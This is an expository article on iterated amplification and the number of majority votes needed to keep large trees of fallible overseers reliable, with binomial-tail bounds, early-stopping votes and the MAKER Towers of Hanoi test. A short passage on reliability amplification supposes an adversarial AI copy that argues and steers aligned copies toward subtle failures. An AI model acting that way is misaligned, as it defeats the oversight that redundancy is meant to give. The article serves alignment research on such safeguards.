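# The cost of majority voting in the question-answering trees of iterated amplification

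## Why a large tree of fallible overseers needs redundancy

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system on questions that no person can answer, or even check, unaided. A person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, copies of the current system answer them, and the person combines the subanswers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from the improved system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks "beyond human scale", such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network. Over many rounds, the method amounts to a very large tree of questions with a fallible overseer at every branching point, and a single mistake may spoil the answer at the top. The standard remedy is to put each question to several copies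 and take the majority answer, which multiplies the work.

### The tree and the training loop

The idealised tree predates the training method. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) imagined a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, which can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best precise account then available of "a human's enlightened judgment".

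The definition doesn't require the consulting to stop. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the tower of copies is infinite and no copy works on the question. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, described a policy that does terminate, in which each copy answers whatever he can himself and splits only what is too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, the first Hugh might see that he could prove it from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma asks for three smaller ones, some further copy can prove his lemma directly, and the copies pass the proofs back up.

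Nobody has a perfect imitation of Hugh, so iterated amplification is an attempt to approximate HCH by training. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model being trained, and Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions one after another, reads the subanswers and writes an answer. A second model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to split questions and combine subanswers as H does. H′ and X together then produce many question-answer pairs, and in a step called distillation, X learns by supervised learning to predict the answers from the questions. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer alone. H can then use X to answer questions that are one split harder, and X learns those next. Each round adds only one step of splitting, but if all goes well, X ends up approximating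 what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say. Below, "overseer" means whichever of H or H′ splits a question or combines subanswers at a given point in the tree, and an "overseer call" is one consultation of one copy.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 vertices. The model learned all five, at worst modestly more slowly than with supervised learning from the true answers. But a hand-coded algorithm split the questions in place of a human, so the experiments provide little evidence about overseers who sometimes make mistakes.

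### How small errors add up

A node is one question in the tree. Let b be the number of subquestions that each node above the bottom level gives rise to, and L the number of levels, with the original question (the root) as the first. The number of nodes is then

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(L−1) = (b^L − 1)/(b − 1).

Let ε, the call error, be the probability that a single copy of the overseer errs at a node even though its inputs are correct. The copy can err in splitting the question or in combining the subanswers. If it asks the wrong subquestions, it can reach a wrong answer even when every subanswer is correct.

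Suppose now that the answer at the root is wrong. Either the overseer there erred on correct subanswers, or one of the subanswers was itself wrong. In the second case, go down to the wrong subanswer and apply the same reasoning to it. The descent must end, at the latest on the bottom level, where there are no subanswers to blame. So behind every wrong root answer stands at least one node where an overseer erred on correct inputs. Each node has a probability of at most ε of being such a node, and the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities. This last fact is the union bound, and it gives

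P(root wrong) ≤ Nε.

The bound holds whether or not errors at different nodes are independent. If they are, the probability of at least one error is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N. The root answer may still be correct after an error, because an overseer higher up may notice that a subanswer makes no sense, or may not have needed it. Both formulas therefore overestimate the probability that the root answer is wrong. The size of the overestimate depends on how well overseers catch each other's mistakes, and it would be rash to rely on that in a tree meant to go beyond what any one of them can check.

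A small tree with b = 10 and L = 4 has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. If the overseer errs once in a thousand calls, Nε is 1.11, which is useless as a bound on a probability but is also the expected number of errors. The exact formula gives a 67% chance of at least one error. With one level fewer the chance would be 10.5%, and with one level more it would be above 99.99%. The tree therefore goes from one that probably has no errors to one that almost certainly has at least one within a couple of levels, around the depth at which N reaches 1/ε. When N is well below 1/ε, the union bound and the exact formula nearly agree. At ε = 0.00001, both give a 1.1% chance of an error in the four-level tree.

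Suppose several copies answer the question at each node and the majority decides. Let δ, the node error, be the probability that the voted answer is wrong although the node's inputs are correct. The earlier argument, descending from the root, still holds with δ in place of ε, so the root answer is wrong with probability at most Nδ. To keep this probability (the tree error) within a tolerance η, it is enough that δ ≤ η/N. For the four-level tree and η = 1%, this condition requires δ to be at most about 9 in a million, some 110 times lower than the single overseer's error rate.

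### A tree with ten levels

The trees people care about are much larger. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader, cousin_it, asked what HCH could do if each person had one day to think and could ask the next level ten questions, with ten levels in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass each other pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it doubted it, arguing that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

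Neither of them calculated the size of the tree in that exchange. With b = 10 and L = 10, it has 1,111,111,111 nodes, including a billion on the bottom level, where people answer without asking anyone else. At one day per node and 365 days per year, this takes about 3 million person-years, even if each question is asked only once. Iterated amplification would not employ a billion people, because X stands in for everything below the top split. But the tree fairly represents the reasoning that X is supposed to reproduce, and its size makes it a good test of any claim about how much work reliability takes.

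At ε = 0.001 the ten-level tree contains about 1.1 million errors on average. Holding the root error to η = 1% by the union bound requires a node error of about 9 × 10⁻¹², or one in 111 billion. No human is that reliable. It is also hard to see how anyone could verify such a figure for a model by direct testing, since finding even one failure would take on the order of a hundred billion trials. For the ten-level tree to be trustworthy, its reliability has to come from how the copies are combined.

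### Reliability amplification

Christiano posed this problem in October 2016 under the name reliability amplification. Capability amplification, the splitting and combining described above, turns many weak agents into a stronger one, but done naively it makes the result less reliable. In his illustration, the combination fails with 10% probability. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* restates the case with models that each misbehave 1% of the time and a combination that draws on ten decisions and fails if any one of them does. The exact figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and Christiano's 10% is the union bound. He warned that repeating this several times can push the failure probability toward 1 even if it started out exponentially small.

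Christiano states the problem a little more formally. He starts with agents that are "ε-close" to benign, which one can picture as a draw that yields an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The task is to combine many such agents into one of similar capability that is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε. In a later post, *universality and security amplification*, he gave an example with figures. A person who wants to watch the world burn on one day in a million should become part of an ensemble that wants to on only one day in a billion. This thousandfold improvement is too small for the ten-level tree. If an ensemble of this quality works at every node for one day, the expected number of bad days is 1.1, and the chance of at least one is again 67%.

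How much a scheme needs redundancy depends on how X learns. If X imitates the amplified overseer, Christiano considered reliability amplification completely necessary, because otherwise reliability falls with every round. If X learns purely by reinforcement from the overseer's approval, an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only about 0.01, so the reward still discourages really harmful acts. Christiano and colleagues trained X by imitation in their experiments, so the need for redundancy there is greater.

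Christiano's scheme uses three agents. They talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each then marks which of the three proposals it approves of, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most approvals. If all three agents are aligned, the outcome is fine. If two are adversaries, the scheme fails, but the probability of that is only about 3ε². Whether the scheme improves on a single agent therefore depends mainly on the case of exactly one adversary, which has a probability of about 3ε. Choosing at random among the three proposals would select the adversary's a third of the time, for a total failure rate of about ε, the same as for a single agent. The two aligned agents must therefore recognise each other, or a good proposal, better than chance. If they cut the adversary's chance of winning from a third to a tenth, failures fall to roughly 0.3ε. If they always recognise each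 other, failures fall to about 3ε². Christiano hoped that even a slight advantage would be enough, since one can repeat the procedure on its own output.

An overseer at a node asks several subquestions and then gives an answer, and majority voting is harder to apply to such a sequence of decisions than to a single one. Three competent copies of the overseer may each begin with a different subquestion because each has a different plan for using the subanswers. If one copy's subquestion is chosen, the rest of the plan depends on that copy, and the vote no longer protects against its failing later. Christiano proposed that the agents develop a joint plan that any of them could continue, and he recognised that this assumes they can do more than vote.

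He also listed three ways this differs from ordinary fault-tolerant computing, where running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer triples the computation and reduces the error rate from ε to the order of ε².

All correct runs of a calculation give the same result, but a question put to an overseer may have many acceptable answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies that pick good answers cannot agree on one of them, the bad answer looks no different from the rest, and adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

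Unlike a faulty processor, an adversary in a discussion can argue, and if it is much cleverer than its two colleagues, it can steer them towards a failure too subtle for them to foresee. Christiano suspected that any scheme needs agents of roughly equal ability.

The last difference is that agents who debate and criticise proposals within a fixed day have less time for the question itself, so the group becomes more reliable but somewhat less capable. Christiano derived a condition for when this trade-off is worthwhile, which bears on how many rounds of training a scheme can support.

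The simplest case removes all three complications. Assume that each node has one correct answer, which every copy gives unless it errs, and that copies err independently with the same probability ε. Voting then only requires counting identical answers, so the copies don't need to debate, can't sway one another, and each keep their whole day. Both assumptions are optimistic. Independence is the more doubtful one, because a majority confirms any mistake that most copies share, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts systematic, undetected errors in research that is hard to supervise. Costs calculated this way are therefore lower bounds.

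Even on these terms, three copies are not enough for a large tree. At ε = 0.001, a majority of three gives δ of about 3 in a million. This cuts the chance of any error in the four-level tree from 67% to 0.3%, well within a tolerance of 1%, but the ten-level tree would still contain about 3,300 wrong nodes.

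## How many votes one node needs

Choosing the tree error η fixes the permitted node error at δ = η/N. Given an estimate of the call error ε, the number of votes each node needs is the smallest k for which a majority of k copies is wrong with probability at most δ. This method is standard in the theory of computing with unreliable answers. In *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, Gu, Li and Xu (2026) briefly describe repeating each of an algorithm's R queries on the order of log R times, taking the majority, and applying the union bound.

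Only the last step requires mathematics. Suppose for now that k is odd, the question is yes-or-no, and the votes are always counted correctly. Having only two possible answers is the worst case for voting, because all the copies that err give the same wrong answer.

### The exact probability

The majority is wrong when at least (k+1)/2 of the k copies err. A particular set of j copies errs, while the other k − j answer correctly, with probability ε^j (1 − ε)^(k−j), and there are C(k, j) ways to choose the set. Adding up the cases gives

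δ = Σ C(k, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(k−j), summed over j from (k+1)/2 to k.

This sum is the upper tail of the binomial distribution. For three votes it is 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or 3ε² − 2ε³, which is about 3ε² when ε is small. The majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 35% of the time at ε = 0.4, which is hardly better than the 40% error rate of one copy.

When ε is small, the first term of the sum dominates, since every further error costs another factor of ε. Hence

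δ ≈ C(k, (k+1)/2) ε^((k+1)/2),

which is 3ε² for three votes, 10ε³ for five, 35ε⁴ for seven and 126ε⁵ for nine. Two extra votes raise the power of ε by one and the coefficient by a factor of less than four. So as a rule of thumb, each extra pair of votes multiplies the node error by a little under 4ε.

Do extra votes always help? Telgarsky (2009), in *Central Binomial Tail Bounds*, answers this by following what happens when two more copies vote. They can change the outcome only if the first k votes were as close as possible, with one side a single vote ahead, and both newcomers vote against that side. Sometimes they overturn a wrong majority, and sometimes a right one. On balance the node error falls by

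(1/2 − ε) · C(k+1, (k+1)/2) · (ε(1 − ε))^((k+1)/2).

This is positive whenever ε is below 1/2. Above 1/2 it is negative, and every extra pair of votes makes the answer worse.

### Bounds that can be solved for k

The exact tail is easy to compute for a given k but hard to solve for k. Two standard bounds on the tail give formulas for k.

The Chernoff bound comes from a short argument that Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, calls the moment method. Let X be the number of wrong votes and λ any positive number. If the majority is wrong, X is at least k/2, and so e^(λX) is at least e^(λk/2). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. So δ is at most the mean of e^(λX) divided by e^(λk/2). Because the copies err independently, that mean is a product of k equal factors, each of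 them εe^λ + (1 − ε). Dividing each factor by e^(λ/2) gives

δ ≤ (ε e^(λ/2) + (1 − ε) e^(−λ/2))^k.

The inequality holds for every positive λ, so one can pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. The two terms in the bracket have the product ε(1 − ε) whatever λ is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. They are equal when e^λ = (1 − ε)/ε, and their sum is then 2√(ε(1 − ε)). Therefore

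δ ≤ (4ε(1 − ε))^(k/2), and it is enough that k ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(4ε(1 − ε))).

Hoeffding's inequality is more general. In the form that *Computing Majority by Constant Depth Majority Circuits with Low Fan-in Gates* (2016) uses, it says that a sum of m independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most e^(−2t²/m). Here m is k and the mean number of wrong votes is kε. For the majority to be wrong, the number of wrong votes must exceed its mean by more than t = k(1/2 − ε). So

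δ ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − ε)²), and it is enough that k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(1/2 − ε)²).

The same result follows from the Chernoff bound, because 4ε(1 − ε) equals 1 − 4(1/2 − ε)² and 1 − x never exceeds e^(−x). Hoeffding's bound therefore never gives a smaller number of votes than Chernoff's.

Telgarsky also derives a sharper bound for odd k. If ε is below 1/2, the node error approaches zero as votes are added, so the error at k votes equals the sum of all later decreases. He shows that this sum is at most half of (4ε(1 − ε))^((k+1)/2).

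### The ten-level tree

At η = 1%, the ten-level tree needs a δ of about 9 × 10⁻¹², so ln(1/δ) is 25.4. The table gives the smallest odd k that satisfies each formula.

| Call error ε | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Telgarsky | Exact tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 53 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 53 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 51 | 49 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 1,273 | 1,247 | 1,213 | 1,107 |

Hoeffding's bound is nearly useless when the overseer rarely errs. As ε goes to zero, the number of votes it requires falls only to 2 ln(1/δ), so in this tree it would require 51 votes even from an overseer who never errs. It does show the margin 1/2 − ε explicitly, and it loses little accuracy when ε is near 1/2. The Chernoff bound is better for estimates by hand, and Telgarsky's version is better still, giving the exact answer here when ε is 0.01 or less. The final choice of k should come from the exact tail, which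 any spreadsheet can sum.

*Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (2022) points out that the ratio between the Chernoff bound and the true probability has no fixed ceiling. However, the ratio grows slowly. For an even number of votes, a lower bound in *Impartial selection with prior information* (2021) shows that the probability that half or more are wrong is at least the Chernoff figure divided by √(2k). Because k depends on δ only through its logarithm, this overestimate adds few votes. In the table, using the bound adds two to six votes for ε up to 0.1, and about 13% at ε = 0.4.

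*Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection* (2025) states Hoeffding's bound correctly but makes an algebra error in applying it, concluding that 12 samples are enough to reduce an error rate of 0.3 to 1%. The bound gives 58, and the exact binomial tail gives 31. With 12 votes and ties broken by a coin toss, the majority would be wrong 7.8% of the time. The 12 is rounded up from 11.5, the value of ln(1/δ)/(1 − 2ε), which is missing the square on the denominator and a factor of 2.

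### How k depends on δ and on ε

The next table gives exact values for a wider range. With ten subquestions per node and η = 1%, its columns correspond to trees of four, seven, ten and thirteen levels.

| Call error ε | δ = 9 × 10⁻⁶ | δ = 9 × 10⁻⁹ | δ = 9 × 10⁻¹² | δ = 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 19 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 31 | 45 | 57 |
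| 0.2 | 41 | 71 | 101 | 133 |
| 0.4 | 451 | 777 | 1,107 | 1,439 |

Along each row, every thousandfold cut in the permitted node error adds roughly the same number of votes: four at ε = 0.01, eight at 0.05 and about thirteen at 0.1. So k grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. An overseer with ε = 0.1 needs exactly three times as many votes to make the node error a billion times smaller. This slow growth is why voting can work in very large trees.

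The number of votes needed rises slowly at first down each column, then very steeply. Near ε = 1/2 it grows as 1/(1/2 − ε)², so halving the distance from chance quadruples the number of votes. At ε = 0.45 the Chernoff bound for the ten-level tree is 5,063 votes, about four times the bound at ε = 0.4. This happens because the expected lead of the right answer, k(1 − 2ε), grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter in the count grows only as √k. The lead has to be several times the scatter, so a lead that grows half as fast needs four times as many votes.

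Both facts appear together in Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, who use a majority of 4 ln(1/δ)/(1 − 2ε)² queries to push the error below δ. That is twice Hoeffding's number, which doesn't matter for their purpose, since they care about rates of growth. It would matter to someone paying for the calls. They also prove a limit in the other direction. Applied to a single yes-or-no question, it says that any method which uses a fixed number T of such queries must err, on at least one of the two possible truths, with probability at least

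(1/4) exp(−T(1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)).

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 9 × 10⁻¹² this rules out fewer than 14 calls. The limit is well below the 45 that a majority vote needs, but it too grows with ln(1/δ), so no cleverer way of reading a fixed number of answers would remove the logarithm. (Votes that stop early can lower the average number of calls, and are a separate matter.)

The table also shows how much longer a more accurate overseer can take per question and still save time overall. In the ten-level tree, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the votes from 45 to 15, so it saves time if each copy spends less than three times as long on its question. Lowering ε from 0.4 to 0.1 saves time if each call takes less than 24 times as long. When copies are barely better than chance, almost any improvement to the single copy takes less time than the votes it saves, so it would be odd to run a large tree on such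 copies.

### Ties and unequal votes

An even number of votes can tie. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) breaks ties at random in its worked example. Under that rule, adding one vote to an odd number does not improve accuracy, because Telgarsky's formulas imply that four votes are wrong exactly as often as three, and six exactly as often as five. If the scheme instead counts a tie as a failure, four votes fail with probability of about 6ε², compared with 3ε² for three. So k should be odd, unless the scheme breaks ties by asking one more copy.

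Votes can also be weighted. The same paper describes an oracle that gives correct answers twice the weight of incorrect ones, so the right answer wins with more than a third of the votes. No such oracle exists, but at ε = 0.4 it would lower the requirement in the ten-level tree from 1,247 votes to 176, according to the general form of the Chernoff bound, which covers any threshold. Even a rough indication of which copies to trust could therefore greatly reduce the number of votes needed when the overseer is weak, provided that the indication is right more often than not when the copies disagree.

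### More than two possible answers

Many questions have more than two possible answers, and then the right answer can win without a majority. It only has to get more votes than each of its rivals. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, analyse this rule, plurality voting. Let p₁ be the probability that a single copy gives the right answer and pᵢ the probability that it gives a particular wrong answer i. If p₁ is larger than every pᵢ, the probability that the vote fails is at most the sum, over all the wrong answers, of

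exp(−k(√p₁ − √pᵢ)²).

The proof applies the moment method again, this time to the difference between two vote counts. Just before its last simplification, it gives the slightly stronger term (1 − (√p₁ − √pᵢ)²)^k. If only one wrong answer is possible, then p₁ = 1 − ε and pᵢ = ε, so this term equals the Chernoff bound (4ε(1 − ε))^(k/2).

Wrong answers are easier to outvote when they differ from one another. Take ε = 0.1 in the ten-level tree. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, the stronger term requires 50 votes. If they spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each with probability 0.01, it requires only 22, even after summing the chances of losing to each of the ten. Voting can also work when the overseer is usually wrong. Suppose each copy is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer would almost never get more than half the votes,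 but a plurality vote among 259 copies meets the ten-level target. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives a more extreme example, in which an answer that appears only 20% of the time can win if the other 80% are all different.

If p₁ is not the largest probability, because some wrong answer is likelier than the right one, the chance of a correct vote shrinks towards zero as k grows, by the second half of the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect in small language models, where a vote of 64 samples does worse than a single sample on most hard science problems.

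McAllister, Sun and Vouk, in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, warn against confusing agreement with correctness, and their model of voting among independently written programs treats the two separately. Two copies that err must agree if there are only two possible answers, but with a million possible answers they would almost never agree, provided they err independently and have no common favourite. The same lead in votes is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is right when the question has many possible answers. One way to use this is to ask for a number or a name even when a yes or no would do.

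With free-form answers, someone must also decide which answers are the same. This is fairly easy in mathematics, where Nguyen and colleagues work with models trained to put the final answer in a marked box, and compare only what is in the box. A paragraph of advice has no such box. If the counter treats different wordings as different answers, it splits the votes for the right answer. Suppose ε = 0.1 and all the errors fall on one wrong answer in one wording, while the correct 90% splits evenly over three wordings that the counter fails to match. To win, the wrong answer now has to beat three rivals with 30% each instead of one with 90%, and the number of votes required by the moment method rises from 50 to 276. If the counter instead groups a subtly wrong answer with the right one, more votes don't help. It is therefore useful to phrase subquestions so that their answers are short and take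 a standard form, even if that means splitting the question further.

### The cost of misjudging ε

All the numbers so far assume that ε is known. One can estimate it directly by giving copies nodes with known answers, along with correct subanswers, and counting the mistakes. This is feasible, unlike testing δ directly. If 3,000 trials produce no errors, ε is at most about 0.001, with 95% confidence. The trials must include splitting as well as combining, and they must resemble the questions in the tree, which is hard to arrange when the tree is meant for questions nobody can check.

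One can also try to estimate the error rate without known answers. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) analyses an estimator that samples m questions, takes n answers to each, and averages over the questions how often an answer differs from the one the model is more likely to give of the two possible answers. The estimate becomes more precise as m and n grow, but it measures the model's disagreement with itself. If the model almost always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the estimated error rate for that question will be low.

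A mistake in ε matters so much because the node error grows roughly as ε to the power (k+1)/2. Suppose someone plans the ten-level tree for ε = 0.01, with 15 copies at each node. If the estimate is right, the node error is 6 × 10⁻¹³ and the union bound on the tree error is 0.07%, below the 1% allowed. If ε is really 0.02, the node error is about 240 times larger, close to the factor of 2⁸ = 256 given by the leading term, and the bound on the tree error rises to 16%. The expected number of wrong nodes is about 200 at ε = 0.05 and about 37,000 at ε = 0.1.

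Allowing for a higher error rate adds relatively few votes. A node needs 19 votes to be safe at ε = 0.02 and 27 at ε = 0.05. A planner who believes that ε is 0.01 but can't rule out 0.05 should therefore use 27, even though 12 of them are probably unnecessary. The planner should use the error rate for the hardest questions in the tree, because the average can be low even when there are a few questions that most copies get wrong. No number of votes is enough for those questions.

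## Stopping the vote early, and a test over a million steps

A vote of fixed size often continues after its result is certain. If 23 of 45 copies have already given the same answer, the other 22 can't change the outcome. Stopping at that point gives the same answers as the full vote, and at ε = 0.1 it lowers the average number of calls from 45 to about 26. Another rule uses even fewer calls by asking one copy at a time and stopping as soon as one answer leads by a fixed number of votes a, the required lead. With a = 12, a vote that begins 12–0 ends after 12 calls, and a closer vote continues until one answer is 12 ahead.

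This rule is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test compares how likely the data are under each of two hypotheses, and stops collecting data once the ratio is large enough to decide. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version for a single yes-or-no question, an algorithm called CheckBit from earlier work by Gu and Xu. CheckBit starts from a probability of 1/2 that the answer is yes, updates it by Bayes' rule after each reply, and stops when it leaves the range from δ to 1 − δ. Each yes multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, and each no divides them by the same number. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, so the algorithm stops once the lead is large enough. If ε is known, a score of 30–18 gives the same odds as 12–0.

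### Error and average cost

The vote is now a version of the gambler's-ruin problem, in which two players with a coins each bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left. A mirror-image argument gives the failure probability. Take any sequence of replies that ends with the wrong answer winning. It contains some number w of wrong replies and w − a right ones, so its probability is ε^w (1 − ε)^(w−a). Reverse every reply, and the right answer wins instead, with probability (1 − ε)^w ε^(w−a). The losing sequence is always less likely than its mirror image by the same factor, (ε/(1 − ε))^a, whatever w is. Since the vote ends sooner or later with probability 1, the node error is

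δ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^a).

For the average cost, follow the lead of the right answer. Each call raises it by one with probability 1 − ε and lowers it by one with probability ε, a gain of 1 − 2ε on average. When the vote ends, the average lead is a(1 − 2δ), or very nearly a. So

average calls ≈ a / (1 − 2ε).

The table shows the results of both formulas for the ten-level tree, where δ must be at most 9 × 10⁻¹². The last column gives the theoretical rate explained below.

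| Call error ε | Required lead a | Average calls | Fixed vote k | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 4.0 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 6.1 | 15 | 5.6 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 10.0 | 27 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 15.0 | 45 | 14.5 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 31.7 | 101 | 30.6 |
| 0.4 | 63 | 315 | 1,107 | 314 |

Early stopping saves more than half the calls when the overseer is accurate and more than two thirds when it is inaccurate. As δ approaches zero, the saving approaches a factor of two for ε near zero and four for ε near 1/2.

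Hardly anything remains to gain beyond this. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for small δ, the average number of calls per yes-or-no question can't be pushed much below

ln(1/δ) / D_KL(ε‖1 − ε), where D_KL(ε‖1 − ε) = (1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. Here it is the average amount by which one reply moves the log odds towards the right answer. The vote has to move the log odds from zero to about ln(1/δ), so the ratio is the number of replies it needs. For finite δ, the earlier limit on votes of fixed size also applies to averages, so at ε = 0.1 stopping early can't bring the average below 13.7 calls. The lead rule averages 15 calls, and part of the difference comes from rounding the required lead up from 11.6 to 12.

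If the planner has underestimated ε, the lead rule also leaves fewer wrong nodes than the fixed vote, because it makes more calls where the copies disagree. With a required lead of 6, planned for ε = 0.01, the ten-level tree has about 24 wrong nodes if ε is really 0.05 and about 2,100 if it is 0.1, compared with about 200 and 37,000 for the fixed vote of 15. Neither rule's results are acceptable, but with the lead rule the planner could notice the mistake, because the average vote would take 7.5 calls at ε = 0.1 instead of the expected 6.1. The number of calls would not give this warning for an error that nearly all copies share.

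### The price in waiting

All 45 copies in a fixed vote can work at once, while under the lead rule later calls depend on earlier replies. The lead rule can still make its calls in rounds. With a required lead of 12, the scheme can ask 12 copies together, then as many more as the leading answer still needs to reach that lead, repeating until it does. This wastes no calls, because the vote can't end before all the replies in a round are in. At ε = 0.1, about 28% of votes finish in one round, 79% within two and 96% within three.

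A parent question has to wait for the slowest of its ten subquestions, which usually takes three or four rounds. If all rounds take equally long, the whole ten-level tree takes about three to five times as long as it would with fixed votes. About one vote in three million also needs more than 45 calls. This happens at about 370 nodes in this tree, and the longest vote probably needs more than 50 calls.

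Asking 20 copies at once avoids most of the delay. It settles 96% of the votes in the first round and uses less than half as many calls as the fixed vote. The right choice depends on whether calls or hours are scarcer, and with human overseers a second round may add a day.

### Asking a second person only on disagreement

Early stopping also works with very small votes. In a vote among three people, the third matters only if the first two disagree, so at a 10% error rate the vote needs 2.18 people on average. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the people with an AI system. A person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

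Let h be the error rate of each person and r that of the AI, with all errors independent. The procedure is wrong if the first person and the AI both err, or if they disagree and the second person errs. Adding up these cases gives an error rate of h² + 2hr − 2h²r, and the average number of people is

1 + h(1 − r) + r(1 − h).

If both error rates are 10%, the result is wrong 2.8% of the time, the same as with three people. The procedure needs 1.18 people on average, a saving of 46%.

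Berger and colleagues tried it on six existing datasets of human and machine judgments, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a three-person vote that stops early, and was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate. It even beat majority votes among 15 people on all six datasets. In five of them, people's judgments correlated more with one another than with the machine's, which helps explain why replacing a person with a machine was worthwhile.

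But the machine alone was more accurate on every dataset. This can happen because two mistaken people outvote a machine that is right, so the formula gives an error rate of h² even if r is zero. The design makes sense where a person must approve each answer, or where nobody yet trusts the machine by itself. A node error of 2.8% is far too high for a large tree, but the same approach could reduce the number of human calls wherever people check a model's work.

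### A million steps without an error

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) announced a much larger test of the lead rule, in which the company's AI Lab and UT Austin used a system they had built, MAKER, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the team required every move to be correct. In an earlier study by Apple researchers, leading reasoning models had failed completely beyond about eight disks.

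MAKER decided each move separately. Each call gave the language model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which became the input for the following step. The strategy fully determined each move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place.

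The strategy determines the correct reply at every step, so the team could estimate each model's error rate on a random sample of steps before paying for a full run. The rates differed between models but hardly changed as the number of disks grew. The team then calculated the lead each model would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and estimated the cost by multiplying the expected number of calls by the price of a call.

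Among the commercial models, gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, had by far the lowest projected cost, although gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini the lowest error rate. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the team found its hosting service less reliable. For some expensive reasoning models, even a single flawless call per step would have cost more than gpt-4.1-mini with voting. By the formulas, a required lead of 3 takes 3.006 calls on average at ε = 0.001, so a model that never errs, and therefore needs only one call, is worth at most about three times the price per call.

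The required lead for gpt-4.1-mini (called a here and k by MAKER's designers) was indeed 3. The formula above gives this lead for any ε between about 0.02% and 0.36%. At each step, the system requested three replies in parallel, and more only if these did not settle the vote. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. With a single call per step and ε = 0.001, there would be about 1,050 errors on average, and the chance of none would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

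After the third round of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so the first three rounds accounted for almost all of the cost. The weaker rule of accepting the first answer to reach three votes would also have produced a perfect solution.

### How the cost grows with the number of steps

Suppose that a task has s steps and that all of them must be right, with a tolerated failure probability η. With η/s allowed for each step, as for the nodes of a tree, the failure formula calls for a lead of about ln(s/η) / ln((1 − ε)/ε). Multiplying the lead by s/(1 − 2ε) gives the total number of calls:

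s · ln(s/η) / ((1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)).

For fixed ε and η, the total grows as s ln s, slightly faster than the length of the task. At ε = 0.001, making the task a thousand times longer adds 1 to the required lead. A puzzle with a billion steps would therefore need a lead of 4 instead of 3, which means a third more calls per step.

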